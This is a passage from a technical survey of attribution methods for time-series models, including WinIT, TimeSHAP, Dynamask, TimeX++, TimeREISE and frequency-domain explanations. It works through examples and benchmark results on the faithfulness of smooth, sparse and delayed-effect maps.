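Now suppose the model's output changes two steps after the input does. $A$ spikes at step 3, and the risk stays at 0.1 until step 5, when it rises to 0.9. The risk does not shift at step 3, so the spike scores zero.

At step 5 the shift is 1.76, but the spike is already part of the known past. The model predicts 0.9 if only the new reading from $A$ is known, and also if only the new reading from $B$ is known. FIT therefore gives both channels the full 1.76, although neither reading at step 5 had any effect. FIT makes this error because it compares the new prediction with the previous one, so it counts a change due only to the passage of time as a shift that any new reading can explain. Tonekaboni and colleagues leave delayed effects out of their study's scope, but suggest handling them with a generator that covers several steps.

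Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, addressed this problem with WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). For a prediction at step $b$, let $i(S)_a^b$ be the change in the predicted distribution when WinIT removes channel $S$ from step $a$ to step $b$. The effect of the single reading at step $a$ is then

$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

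or simply $i(S)_a^a$ when $b = a$. Removing a whole stretch matters because later readings in the channel could otherwise restore the missing information. Leung and colleagues measure the change by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. The final score averages over the predictions in a window of $N$ steps:

$$I(S,a) = \frac{1}{\hat N + 1} \sum_{b=a}^{a+\hat N} I(S,a,b), \qquad \hat N = \min(N-1,\, T-a)$$

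In the example, removing $A$ at steps 3 through 5 removes the spike and lowers the risk at step 5 from 0.9 to 0.1. The probability of the other outcome rises by the same amount, so the total change is 1.6. Removing $A$ only at steps 4 and 5 leaves the spike in place and does not change the prediction. The spike's effect on the prediction at step 5 is therefore $1.6 - 0 = 1.6$. With a window of three, WinIT averages this with the spike's effects on the predictions at steps 3 and 4, which are both zero, giving 0.53.

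| Reading | FIT | WinIT, window of 2 | WinIT, window of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ at step 3 (the spike) | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| $A$ at step 5 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ at step 5 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |

A window of two misses the spike because it ends before the risk rises. A window can also be too long. If the risk had risen for only one step, a window of ten would reduce the spike's score to 0.16.

WinIT's scores also depend on the order in which it removes readings. Within a window, one channel's scores for a given prediction add up to the effect of removing all of that channel's readings, because the intermediate terms cancel. WinIT splits this total among the readings by removing the latest first and working backwards. If $A$ spikes at steps 3 and 4, and either spike alone would be enough to produce the prediction at step 6, the spike at step 3 gets all the credit. Shapley values would split the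 credit equally. If the two spikes are in different channels, removing either channel alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

The generator draws the missing stretch using only readings from before step $a$. It doesn't use what the other channels record during that stretch, so on an ECG, the redrawn lead could be inconsistent with the remaining leads.

### Tests with a known delay

Leung and colleagues created a Delayed Spike dataset, in which the label changes two steps after the spike. The areas under the precision–recall curve were:

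| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT, window of 10 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |

FIT fell from near the top to the bottom, consistent with the worked example. The average rank it gave the true spike worsened from 1.02 to 168. If the series had the original 80 steps and three channels, random ordering would give the spike an average rank of about 120. The delay barely affected DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input. Dynamask's figures are hard to interpret because its nearly binary scores produce many ties.

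WinIT improved sharply as the window grew to three, the shortest that spans a two-step delay, and then levelled off. In practice the longest delay is usually unknown, and Leung and colleagues leave automatic window selection to future work. On the original State data, WinIT scored 0.260, slightly below Dynamask's 0.278 and above FIT's 0.230.

On MIMIC-III, removing the 50 highest-scored readings lowered a mortality model's AUROC by 0.099 when WinIT assigned the scores, 0.082 when Dynamask did, and 0.073 when FIT did. This test also overwrote all later readings in the same channel, which favours methods that highlight early readings. WinIT still ranked first when the overwriting stopped as soon as the channel had changed by one standard deviation.

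Synthetic delays with one decisive spike are an easy case, though. On the two-variable model $f_2$, both FIT and WinIT assigned zero importance to an earlier reading that the model used directly.

### TimeSHAP and long histories

Some models respond to a history of hundreds of events. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past, called the hidden state, from one event to the next. Applying KernelSHAP only to the newest event leaves the hidden state unchanged, so earlier events receive no attribution. TimeSHAP instead alters the whole input table and reruns the network from the start.

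TimeSHAP scores events by treating each time step as a unit and replacing the ones it leaves out with average values in every channel. It scores features by treating each channel as a unit and replacing the entire history of any channel it leaves out. It can also score individual readings, but only those of important features at important events, and it groups the rest. Two important events and three important features give 13 units, regardless of the history's length.

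Even the event scores are too expensive for a long history, so TimeSHAP first prunes it:

1. Split the sequence into the newest event and everything before it.
2. Calculate exact Shapley values for the two parts, which takes four combinations.
3. If the older part's value is at least as large as a tolerance, move the split back one event and repeat.
4. Once the value falls below the tolerance, treat everything before the split as a single unit.

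The number of splits grows only linearly with the length of the history. But pruning can hide old events whose effects cancel out, as can Dynamic WindowSHAP's splitting.

Bento and colleagues explained a model that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account, using a dataset of about 20 million events. On 1,000 sequences the model had flagged, a tolerance of 0.025 reduced the median number of units from 138.5 to 14. The share of sequences short enough to compute exact Shapley values rose from 10% to 58%. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times, still large enough to make individual scores unreliable.

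On average, the newest event contributed 41% of the model's score. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the newest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a transaction followed that change, which is a familiar fraud pattern. The client's age also had considerable weight in the attributions, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. The audit makes it more plausible that the model used age, but Bento and colleagues did not test the event scores against a known answer.

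Event scores also do not show whether the order of events matters. Suppose one model flags an account only if a password change comes before a transfer, and another flags it if both occur in any order. For an account with a password change followed by a transfer, each event gets a Shapley value of ½ under either model. Swapping the events would distinguish the models, because only the first would stop flagging the account, but none of these methods swaps events.

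TimeSHAP, as published, explains a single prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts it to intensive care predictions that are updated over time, explaining each prediction using the time steps up to that point.

### Cropping the series

Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, offers a way to do this with any attribution method. The Time Forward Tunnel cuts the series off at step $t$, takes the model's prediction there as the output to explain, and runs the chosen method $\mathcal{A}$ on what remains:

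$$\text{Tunnel}(\mathcal{A})(x)_t = \mathcal{A}(x_{1:t})_t$$

Cropping keeps future readings out of the model's input, which is essential for a network that processes a series in both directions. It also keeps them out of any blurring, averaging or sliding window applied to the cropped series.

The formula keeps only the newest reading's score, so it misses delayed effects. In the example, occlusion would score the spike at step 3 only by its effect on the prediction at step 3, which had not yet changed. Enguehard's software library can also return a full map of scores for past readings at each prediction. The map for step 5 correctly credits the spike, because removing it lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.1.

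Temporal Integrated Gradients, from the same library, also crops the series, but it keeps the earlier readings at their real values and scales only the newest one. This makes the altered series more realistic, but the method can measure only immediate effects. Enguehard's paper gives no experimental results for either method.

### A later test on running predictions

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) applied 14 methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes from 231 variables. Scoring every past reading for every prediction in a week's stay of 2,016 steps would require about 470 million scores. The study compared attribution maps for two consecutive steps in each of two patients. Gradient, SHAP and ablation maps changed considerably within five minutes, and the gradient and SHAP maps assigned most of the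 attribution to the current step. FIT's scores changed abruptly over time, which the study suggests may be because its KL divergence treats each time step in isolation.

This is weak evidence that the maps were unfaithful. The study judged them by eye, and a model may depend mostly on the newest readings. Both patients were already in circulatory failure at the chosen time steps, while the task is to predict its onset in patients who are not. The maps may therefore explain outputs that the model was not trained to produce. Combining thousands of maps also remains a practical problem, because averaging them would hide when each reading took effect.

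### A separate map for each forecast step

Each step of a forecast may also depend on different past readings. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, defined each explanation for a single horizon. Their electricity data has six inputs over 168 hours, so each horizon has 1,008 scores, and 12 horizons have 12,096. One of their forecasting methods trains a separate model for every horizon, so a single map for all horizons would mix the explanations of 12 models.

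*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes a larger table that also records which channel each forecast belongs to. For seven channels with 24 past and 24 future steps, this table would need 28,224 scores. NVExplain's lag-by-horizon tables are a more compact alternative.

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) calculates a Shapley value for each pair of past reading and forecast value, which it estimates by restoring readings in a random order and then in the reverse order. In a synthetic test with 24 input steps, one channel mattered only at steps 8 to 11 and another only at steps 16 to 19. The correct average positions were 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap's estimates were 9.7 and 17.0. In another test, where the planted effect shrank by 15% with each step into the future, its scores followed the decline.

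TempShap scores each reading by its effect on the forecast's squared error. Suppose a reading raises a forecast from 10 to 12. If the true value turns out to be 14, the squared error falls from 16 to 4 and the reading scores +12. If the true value is 10, the error rises from 0 to 4 and the reading scores −4. The reading raised the forecast by 2 in both cases, so the score measures whether the reading made the forecast more accurate, not how it changed the forecast. Computing the score also requires the true value, which was unknown when the model made the forecast, and Zhao and colleagues describe TempShap as an explanation after the fact. They also tested a version that explains the forecast directly, and its estimates matched the exact Shapley values for a linear forecaster.

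On real weather, electricity and exchange-rate data, most channels' importance was spread almost evenly over the 24 input steps. But these importance scores are averaged over all forecast horizons, so they could look flat even if near forecasts depended on recent readings and distant forecasts on older ones.

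## Deciding whether a map should be smooth and sparse

An attribution map with a few solid blocks of high scores is easier to read than one with hundreds of scattered spikes. Many methods for time series therefore favour maps that are smooth, meaning that neighbouring scores are similar, or sparse, meaning that few scores are high. But imposing these qualities can credit readings the model never used, or take credit away from readings it did use.

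### What the continuity measure rewards

The usual measure of continuity is the mean absolute difference between neighbouring scores. For one channel with $T$ time steps it is

$$C(\phi) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} |\phi_{t+1} - \phi_t|$$

and a lower value means a smoother map. Suppose a model reads six values and uses only the third. The faithful map is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which has two jumps of 1 among its five differences and so scores 0.4. Averaging each score with its neighbours gives (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0), which scores 0.133. The second map counts as three times better, yet it puts two thirds of its weight on values the model ignores.

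The result also depends on scale. If we rescale both maps so that the highest score is 1, the second becomes (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and both maps score 0.4. On rescaled maps, the differences around a single peak add up to 2 however wide the peak is, unless it touches either end of the series, so the measure reflects how often the scores rise and fall rather than how far the credit has spread.

There are still good reasons to smooth some maps. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 12 attribution methods, traces the roughness of gradient-based maps partly to noisy gradients. If three neighbouring scores have the same true value and independent errors, averaging them cuts the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. Real patterns also tend to span several steps. If a model responds to the whole QRS complex of a heartbeat, gaps in the map are probably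 errors, and filling them makes the map more faithful. Scoring whole segments has a similar effect, since all the readings in a segment share one score.

A jagged map can also be accurate. The network in *Time to Focus* begins with filters that cover 11 readings and move four steps at a time. Each filter therefore covers three of every four readings three times, and the fourth only twice. A network like this may treat neighbouring readings differently, and smoothing the map would hide the difference.

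### How Dynamask works

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) introduced in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, has separate settings for smoothness and sparsity. It looks for a small set of readings that is enough to reproduce the model's prediction. The explanation is a *mask* $M$, a table with the same shape as the series and entries between 0 and 1. An entry of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, and a lower entry blends it with values from the same channel at nearby times. In one version, the altered reading is

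$$\tilde{x}_{t,d} = m_{t,d}\, x_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d})\, \mu_{t,d}$$

where $\mu_{t,d}$ is the channel's average from $W$ steps before $t$ to $W$ steps after. A second version applies a blur that widens as the entry falls, and a third averages only past readings, which keeps out later values.

Blending only partly flattens local events, such as a sudden rise in blood pressure, because the average includes the reading itself. If three readings are 1, 5 and 1 and $W$ is 1, an entry of 0 replaces the 5 with 7/3, which leaves a third of the peak's height above its neighbors. On a steady rise, the average equals the reading, so changing the entry has no effect on the prediction and only the penalties determine the score.

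Dynamask starts with every entry at 0.5 and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a\, \mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c\, \mathcal{L}_c(M)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_e$, is the prediction error. It measures how far masking the series moves the output from the original prediction, using squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification.

The area penalty $\mathcal{L}_a$ controls sparsity. The user chooses a fraction $a$ of the readings to highlight. Dynamask sorts the mask's entries from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the ones make up the fraction $a$. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. The smoothness penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring entries:

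$$\mathcal{L}_c(M) = \sum_{t,d} |m_{t+1,d} - m_{t,d}|$$

The six-value example shows how the two penalties conflict. With $a = 1/6$, the list is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1):

| Mask | Area penalty | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Ignoring the prediction error, the spread-out mask has the lower total whenever $\lambda_c$ is more than half of $\lambda_a$. In a typical run, $\lambda_a$ grows from 0.1 to 100, so the prediction error dominates at first and the area penalty later pushes the mask entries towards 0 or 1.

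When the mask is nearly binary, the smoothness penalty roughly counts the edges of its blocks. Suppose the model uses the second and fourth of six readings. The correct mask, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), has a penalty of 4. Filling the gap lowers the penalty to 2 but highlights a reading the model does not use. If the area setting allows only two readings, (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) also has a penalty of 2, but it leaves out the fourth reading, which the model uses.

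Crabbé and van der Schaar make this penalty optional and describe continuity as a prior belief or a user preference. One way to check its effect is to fit the mask twice at the same area, with and without the penalty. If the prediction error is clearly higher with the penalty, smoothing has removed evidence that the model needs.

### What a sparse mask leaves out

Instead of choosing the area, a user can search for the smallest one that keeps the prediction error below a tolerance. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result an *extremal mask*. But this mask can leave out readings that the model used. In the earlier ECG, either of the two abnormal beats is enough for the model, so an extremal mask needs to keep only one.

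Dynamask also has a deletion version, which finds the readings whose removal changes the prediction most. For this model it has to highlight both beats, since removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction. If the model needed both beats, the original version would have to keep both, while the deletion version would only have to highlight one.

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose two measures for any set $A$ of readings in a mask, *mask information* and *mask entropy*:

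$$I_M(A) = -\sum_{(t,d) \in A} \ln(1 - m_{t,d})$$

$$S_M(A) = -\sum_{(t,d) \in A} \big[ m_{t,d} \ln m_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d}) \ln (1 - m_{t,d}) \big]$$

Information grows as a mask's entries approach 1. Entropy is highest when every entry is 0.5 and zero when every entry is 0 or 1. In the paper's example, one mask over ten readings has three entries of 0.9 and seven of 0, while another has ten entries of 0.5. Both contain about 6.9 units of information, but their entropies are 0.98 and 6.93. The first mask is easier to read because it picks out three readings. Entropy does not measure faithfulness, though, since a binary mask that highlights the wrong readings also has zero entropy.

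One of Dynamask's synthetic tests shows how easily the two can be confused. The model adds up the squares of 130 of the 2,500 readings. Dynamask and four other methods had nearly perfect precision, but recall was 0.58 for Dynamask and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others.

This version of recall averages over every possible threshold, so for a map scaled from 0 to 1, it equals the mean score of the relevant readings. In a sum of squares, each reading contributes its own square, and the squares of 130 normally distributed readings average about an eighth of the largest square. A map with exactly the right contributions would therefore have a recall of about 0.13. Dynamask's recall is higher because its scores are nearly binary, not because it describes the model more accurately.

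### Learning the replacement values

ExtrMask, which Enguehard introduced in 2023, learns both the mask and a network that produces the replacement values, whereas Dynamask produces them with a fixed rule. The replacements can then draw on patterns from distant parts of the series. But the network could copy the original series, which would leave the prediction unchanged even if the mask highlighted nothing. To prevent this, ExtrMask also penalises large replacement values.

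ContraLSP (2024) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing similar and dissimilar examples. It steers the replacements towards series unlike the one it is explaining and learns a mask that is sparse, nearly binary and smooth over time. However, replacements that resemble another class may add evidence for that class as well as remove evidence for the original one.

TimeX (2023) trains a copy of the classifier to behave consistently with the original when it receives masked series. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEX++*, object that this training requires access to the classifier's internal structure and that two models can agree while their explanations differ. They also argue that the masked inputs in all three methods can be unlike anything the original classifier learned from.

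### TimeX++ and the information bottleneck

Their alternative, TimeX++, starts from the *information bottleneck*, the principle of keeping as little of the input as possible while preserving what predicts the label. If $X$ is the series, $X'$ the part that the explanation keeps and $Y$ the label, the aim is to minimise

$$I(X; X') - \alpha\, I(X'; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Liu and colleagues show that poor explanations can do well on this objective.

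In the first example from Liu and colleagues, every reading is randomly 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if one particular reading is positive. An explainer could keep any reading of −1 when the label is 1, and any reading of 1 when the label is 0. The value it keeps reveals the label perfectly, even though that reading usually isn't the one that determines the label. The researchers call this *signalling* and prevent it by running the original classifier on the explanation, so the explainer isn't rewarded for a code the classifier can't decode.

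The second problem is that the objective can favour keeping many readings over keeping one. Suppose the label depends on a single reading, which is the sum of many earlier coin flips plus some noise. This reading can take any value on a continuous scale, so its mutual information with the series is infinite, while each coin flip contains only one bit. The objective therefore favours keeping all the coin flips over the reading that determines the label. Liu and colleagues replace the mutual information term with penalties on the number of readings kept and on uncertainty about which to keep.

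The penalty they actually use is different. A network gives each reading a probability $\pi_{t,d}$ of staying in the explanation, and the penalty is

$$\sum_{t,d} \left[ \pi_{t,d} \ln \frac{\pi_{t,d}}{r} + (1-\pi_{t,d}) \ln \frac{1-\pi_{t,d}}{1-r} \right]$$

For ten of the 11 datasets, $r$ is 0.5. Each term in the penalty is then zero when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.69 when it is 0 or 1, so the penalty encourages neither sparse nor definite masks. The derivation reverses the sign of the uncertainty term. The masks are still definite because a separate step converts the probabilities to binary values.

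TimeX++ uses the kind of generator described earlier to keep masked inputs close to the data. The generator fills in the hidden readings realistically but may restore the evidence they held. On one synthetic dataset, the altered series diverged from the original data by 0.060 with the generator, 0.325 with averages as replacements, and 0.498 with random noise that had the data's mean and spread. By a second measure of distance, noise was closer to the data than the generator on that dataset (0.009 versus 0.078), but the generator was closest on the other three.

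TimeX++ also penalises differences between neighbouring probabilities. On ECGs, removing this continuity penalty lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.660 to 0.607. Maps there are scored against the QRS complex, an unbroken stretch of readings, so the penalty would probably improve the score whichever readings the classifier had used. On a dataset of human activities, Liu and colleagues set the penalty to zero.

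The 2026 extension, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, uses the same kind of mask to build *counterfactuals*, which are altered inputs that change the model's prediction. It can alter only the readings the mask selects, and it lowers $r$ to 0.1 so that the mask selects few. On ECGs, it produced the intended class 85% of the time while altering about 8% of the readings. This shows that the classifier responds to changes in those readings, but the original prediction may not have depended on them, because an alteration can also add new evidence.

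For counterfactuals, the continuity penalty improved results on a synthetic dataset but worsened them on ECGs, which the paper attributes to the important ECG patterns lying in several separate segments. On ECGs, the penalty therefore helped attribution maps match the annotated complexes but made it harder to change the classifier's prediction. The paper gives no figures for the counterfactual comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

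### Random masks in TimeREISE

Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022), in *TimeREISE*, obtain smooth maps without a smoothness penalty. Their method multiplies the series by thousands of random masks and records the classifier's score each time. A reading's attribution is the average classifier score over the masks, weighted by how much of the reading each mask keeps:

$$\phi_{t,d} = \frac{\sum_n f(x \odot M_n)\, M_{n,t,d}}{\sum_n M_{n,t,d}}$$

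TimeREISE draws each mask on a shortened time axis and interpolates it to full length, so it usually keeps or removes neighbouring readings together. It combines masks that differ in block size and in how much of the series they keep, so users don't have to guess how long the evidence is. Finally, it rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

The smoothness comes from the masks, not from the model. In the earlier six-value example, the output is 1 when the third value is present and 0 otherwise. If the masks keep or remove values in pairs, with equal probability, the third and fourth values always appear together, so the rescaled map is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Adding an equal number of masks that treat each value separately gives (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). The finer masks halve the credit that the fourth value wrongly receives but do not remove it.

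Across 17 datasets, TimeREISE had an average continuity of 0.027, compared with 0.057 for occlusion, the next smoothest of six methods. It also did best on a deletion test, which removes the highest-scored readings first and tracks the classifier's accuracy. Its average area under the accuracy curve was 0.252, compared with 0.322 to 0.339 for the others (lower is better).

This does not mean that smoothness made the maps more faithful. TimeREISE came first in the deletion test on all but four datasets, and those four were among the five where its maps were smoothest. On 1,543-step recordings of road surfaces, the differences between consecutive scores in its maps add up to only about 2.3, so a typical map has little more than one peak. The five datasets with the smoothest maps also have the longest series, so the masks may have been too coarse for them. Mercier and colleagues warn that a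 smoother map "might conflict with the exact correctness" of its scores.

### Whether smoother maps do better in tests

The older results from *Time to Focus* show how weak the link between smoothness and faithfulness can be. Mercier and colleagues explained a convolutional network on six datasets, using 100 test series from each. They measured each map's continuity and the share of readings needed to restore 90% of the network's original predictions. To find that share, they started from a series of zeros and added the real readings in order of their scores, highest first. The table gives both measures, and lower is better for each.

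| Dataset | Dynamask | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 0.0282, 1% | 0.0623, 1% | 0.1423, 1% |
| CharacterTrajectories | 0.0014, 55% | 0.0183, 19% | 0.1086, 15% |
| ECG5000 | 0.0252, 18% | 0.0419, 9% | 0.0641, 8% |
| FaceDetection | 0.0107, 100% | 0.0367, 16% | 0.1671, 70% |
| FordA | 0.0159, 50% | 0.0535, 43% | 0.1973, 90% |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 0.0015, 61% | 0.0284, 33% | 0.1795, 16% |

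Dynamask had the smoothest maps on every dataset except FaceDetection, where LIME's were smoother. It also needed the most readings of all 12 methods on CharacterTrajectories, FaceDetection and UWaveGestureLibraryAll. KernelSHAP's maps on UWaveGestureLibraryAll were about 120 times rougher than Dynamask's, but their top 16% of readings had as much effect as Dynamask's top 61%. Roughness was not an advantage in itself, since KernelSHAP did badly on FordA and FaceDetection.

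Mercier and colleagues give two reasons for Dynamask's results. Smoothing adds less important readings to the highlighted set, and nearly binary scores do not rank the readings within it. The second problem arises partly because the test requires a full ranking. Dynamask's maps also did not change when the researchers slightly altered the input, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave every series the same map would be just as stable.

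NVExplain (2026), Li and colleagues' forecasting method, produces much smoother maps than TimeSHAP. On weather data, its map had a total variation of 0.010, against 0.474 for TimeSHAP. Li and colleagues do not define total variation, but it usually means the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring scores.

NVExplain moves the input window forward one step at a time and measures how far the forecaster's internal representation shifts, which gives a distance $m$ for each step. The score of lag $j$ for horizon $h$ in a forecast made at time $t$ is a running sum of these distances:

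$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, e^{-a/s_h}$$

Here $s_h$ grows with the horizon, so distant forecasts take in more of the past. A final step converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

The scores of neighbouring lags differ by only one term of the sum, and these terms tend to shrink as the lag grows, so a smooth map is likely for any model. More seriously, no term can be negative, so the score never falls as the lag increases. If the latest three distances are 3, 1 and 2 and their weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.36, the scores are 3, 3.6 and 4.32. The oldest lag would rank first whatever the distances were. The published weather map instead puts the most weight on recent lags, which would happen if the software adds the terms in the opposite direction. Even then, the ranking would be the same for every model.

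This matters for the faithfulness test, which replaces the top-ranked lags with the dataset's average. A horizon passes if its forecast changes by at least a minimum amount and clearly more than when random or low-ranked lags are replaced. If the top-ranked lags are always the most recent, a high pass rate may show only that the forecaster relies on recent values.

Li and colleagues report total variation for the weather data alone, so their results cannot show whether faithfulness follows the smoothness of the maps across datasets. The nearest substitute is the jitter of the forecaster's internal representation over time, from which NVExplain builds its maps:

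| Dataset | Jitter (lower is smoother) | NVExplain pass rate | TimeSHAP pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.35 | 96.3% | 64.8% |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.46 | 67.1% | 44.4% |
| Exchange rates | 0.51 | 88.9% | 67.6% |
| ETTh1 (electricity) | 0.82 | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The pass rates do not fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that smoother internal dynamics make NVExplain more reliable. Its pass rate was highest on ETTh1, where the representation was roughest, and lowest on influenza-like illness, where the representation was second smoothest. TimeSHAP's pass rate on ETTh1 was just as high.

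## Explaining predictions that depend on frequency

Penalties that encourage smooth, sparse attributions suit evidence that lies in a few compact stretches of a series. A frequency, such as the pitch of a voice, is spread across the whole recording, so even a correct map of which time steps matter can fail to show it.

### How a rhythm spreads across a time map

Suppose a series of 1,000 readings is a cosine that completes 50 cycles, and a model measures how strong that cosine is:

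$$f(x) = \frac{2}{1000} \sum_{t} x_t \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 50\, t}{1000}\right)$$

The output is 1. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients and independent Shapley values agree when the replacement value is zero. Both give the reading at time $t$ a score of $0.002\cos^2(2\pi \cdot 50\,t/1000)$. The scores correctly add up to 1, but none is larger than 0.002, and the map has 100 identical humps. A map over frequencies would assign the whole score to one frequency.

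*Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) tests integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME on recurrent and convolutional networks. In some of the simulated datasets, the label depended on a pattern at particular time steps, and in others on a *latent feature*, such as the dominant frequency, that no single stretch of the series contains. The methods failed to reveal the latent features, which the paper describes as a systematic failure.

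The extended version, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), reports ten experiments. The label depends on a short pattern in four of them, and on the frequency, phase (starting point in the cycle) or amplitude of the dominant sine wave in the other six. No experiment tests trend, which Schröder and colleagues also call a latent feature. A convolutional network classified 96% of the series correctly when the label depended on frequency or phase, and 99.8% when it depended on amplitude, so it had learned these features. One recurrent network scored only 52% on phase, close to guessing, so no map of that network could have revealed phase.

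The study concludes that the maps were not interpretable. They may still have been faithful, since the correct map in the cosine example would look just as uninformative. The study recommends counterfactuals when heat maps are unreadable. In its examples, a similar series from the other class made the difference in amplitude or phase easy to see.

### The pitch of a voice

A frequency map can add useful information to an explanation of a speech model. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) explains a network that tells male from female speakers in AudioMNIST, a dataset of 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9. The network takes raw sound as input, with 8,000 readings per recording, and is right 92% of the time.

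For one female speaker, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) spread the credit almost evenly over the loud part of the recording. The frequency map of the same prediction had peaks between 180 and 200 Hz and at multiples of that pitch. The first peak is within the usual range for the basic pitch of a female voice (165–255 Hz). Averaged over 1,500 recordings of men, the highest scores were at 99–156 Hz, almost entirely within the usual male range (85–155 Hz), and in two narrow bands at higher frequencies.

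These maps are plausible because they agree with what is known about voices. A second experiment is better evidence of faithfulness, because Vielhaben and colleagues knew what the network relied on. They trained a network to recognise the digits after adding low-pitched noise to the zeros only. It then classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whichever digit the person had said. Its frequency map showed most of the relevance below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The only visible sign of the noise in the time map was that the silence before and after the digit had become relevant.

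### Placing an inverse Fourier transform before the model

These networks had never received frequencies as input. To explain such a model in frequencies, let $F$ be the Fourier transform, $z = F(x)$ the series expressed as frequency components, and $F^{-1}$ the inverse transform, which turns the components back into the original readings. The wrapped model is

$$g(z) = f\big(F^{-1}(z)\big)$$

The wrapper $g$ gives the same output as $f$ but takes frequencies as inputs, so an attribution method applied to $g$ scores frequencies. The original model needs no retraining. Few software packages offer frequency maps, but almost any existing method can produce one when applied to $g$.

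DFT-LRP, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, does this for LRP. Relevance first flows back through the network to the readings, as usual, and then one layer further to the frequencies. If component $k$ has strength $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, each of the $N$ readings is a sum of waves:

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_k r_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right)$$

DFT-LRP divides the relevance $R_n$ of each reading among the waves in proportion to what each contributed to it. The relevance of frequency $k$ is therefore

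$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N} \sum_n \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right) \frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

(The published formula omits $\sqrt N$ and has a minus sign before $\varphi_k$.) Both maps have the same total relevance, so the frequency map only redistributes it.

A frequency's relevance is proportional to its strength, so the map compares the series with one that lacks that frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues also studied an ECG classifier and found that frequency zero, the average of the signal, scored highest in 44.3% of the test beats. They concluded that the network relies on the average rather than the features cardiologists use. But the average could score highly even if it were the same for every beat and so could not help separate the classes. A more direct test would be to shift the beats up and down and record the change in output.

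A prediction can depend on a particular frequency at a particular time. The short-time Fourier transform analyses one window of the series at a time to show which frequencies occur when, but short windows make nearby frequencies harder to tell apart. Vielhaben and colleagues measured this effect with series of 2,560 readings, in which a network had to detect waves of 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles among many others. When they transformed the whole series at once, 94% of the positive relevance went to the correct frequencies. The share fell to 80% with windows half the length of the series and 36% with windows a tenth of its length. These shortest windows cannot separate waves that differ by much less than ten cycles per series.

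Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, generalise the wrapper to any transformation that can be reversed. Besides frequency and time-frequency, they propose two spaces that change what a replacement value of zero means:

- **Difference space** lists the changes between consecutive readings, so zero means "no change". This suits ECGs, where a quiet stretch is a flat line at any level.
- **Min-zero space** shifts the series so that its lowest value is zero and stores the shift as an extra input. This suits power use, where standardizing the data would otherwise turn "switched off" into a negative number.

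To compare time and frequency attributions, Rezaei and Liu set every input with a non-negligible score to zero and counted how often the predicted label changed. On FordA, a two-class dataset of engine noise, this changed 52% of the labels with DeepLIFT's time maps and 97% with its frequency maps. The frequency maps were also much sparser.

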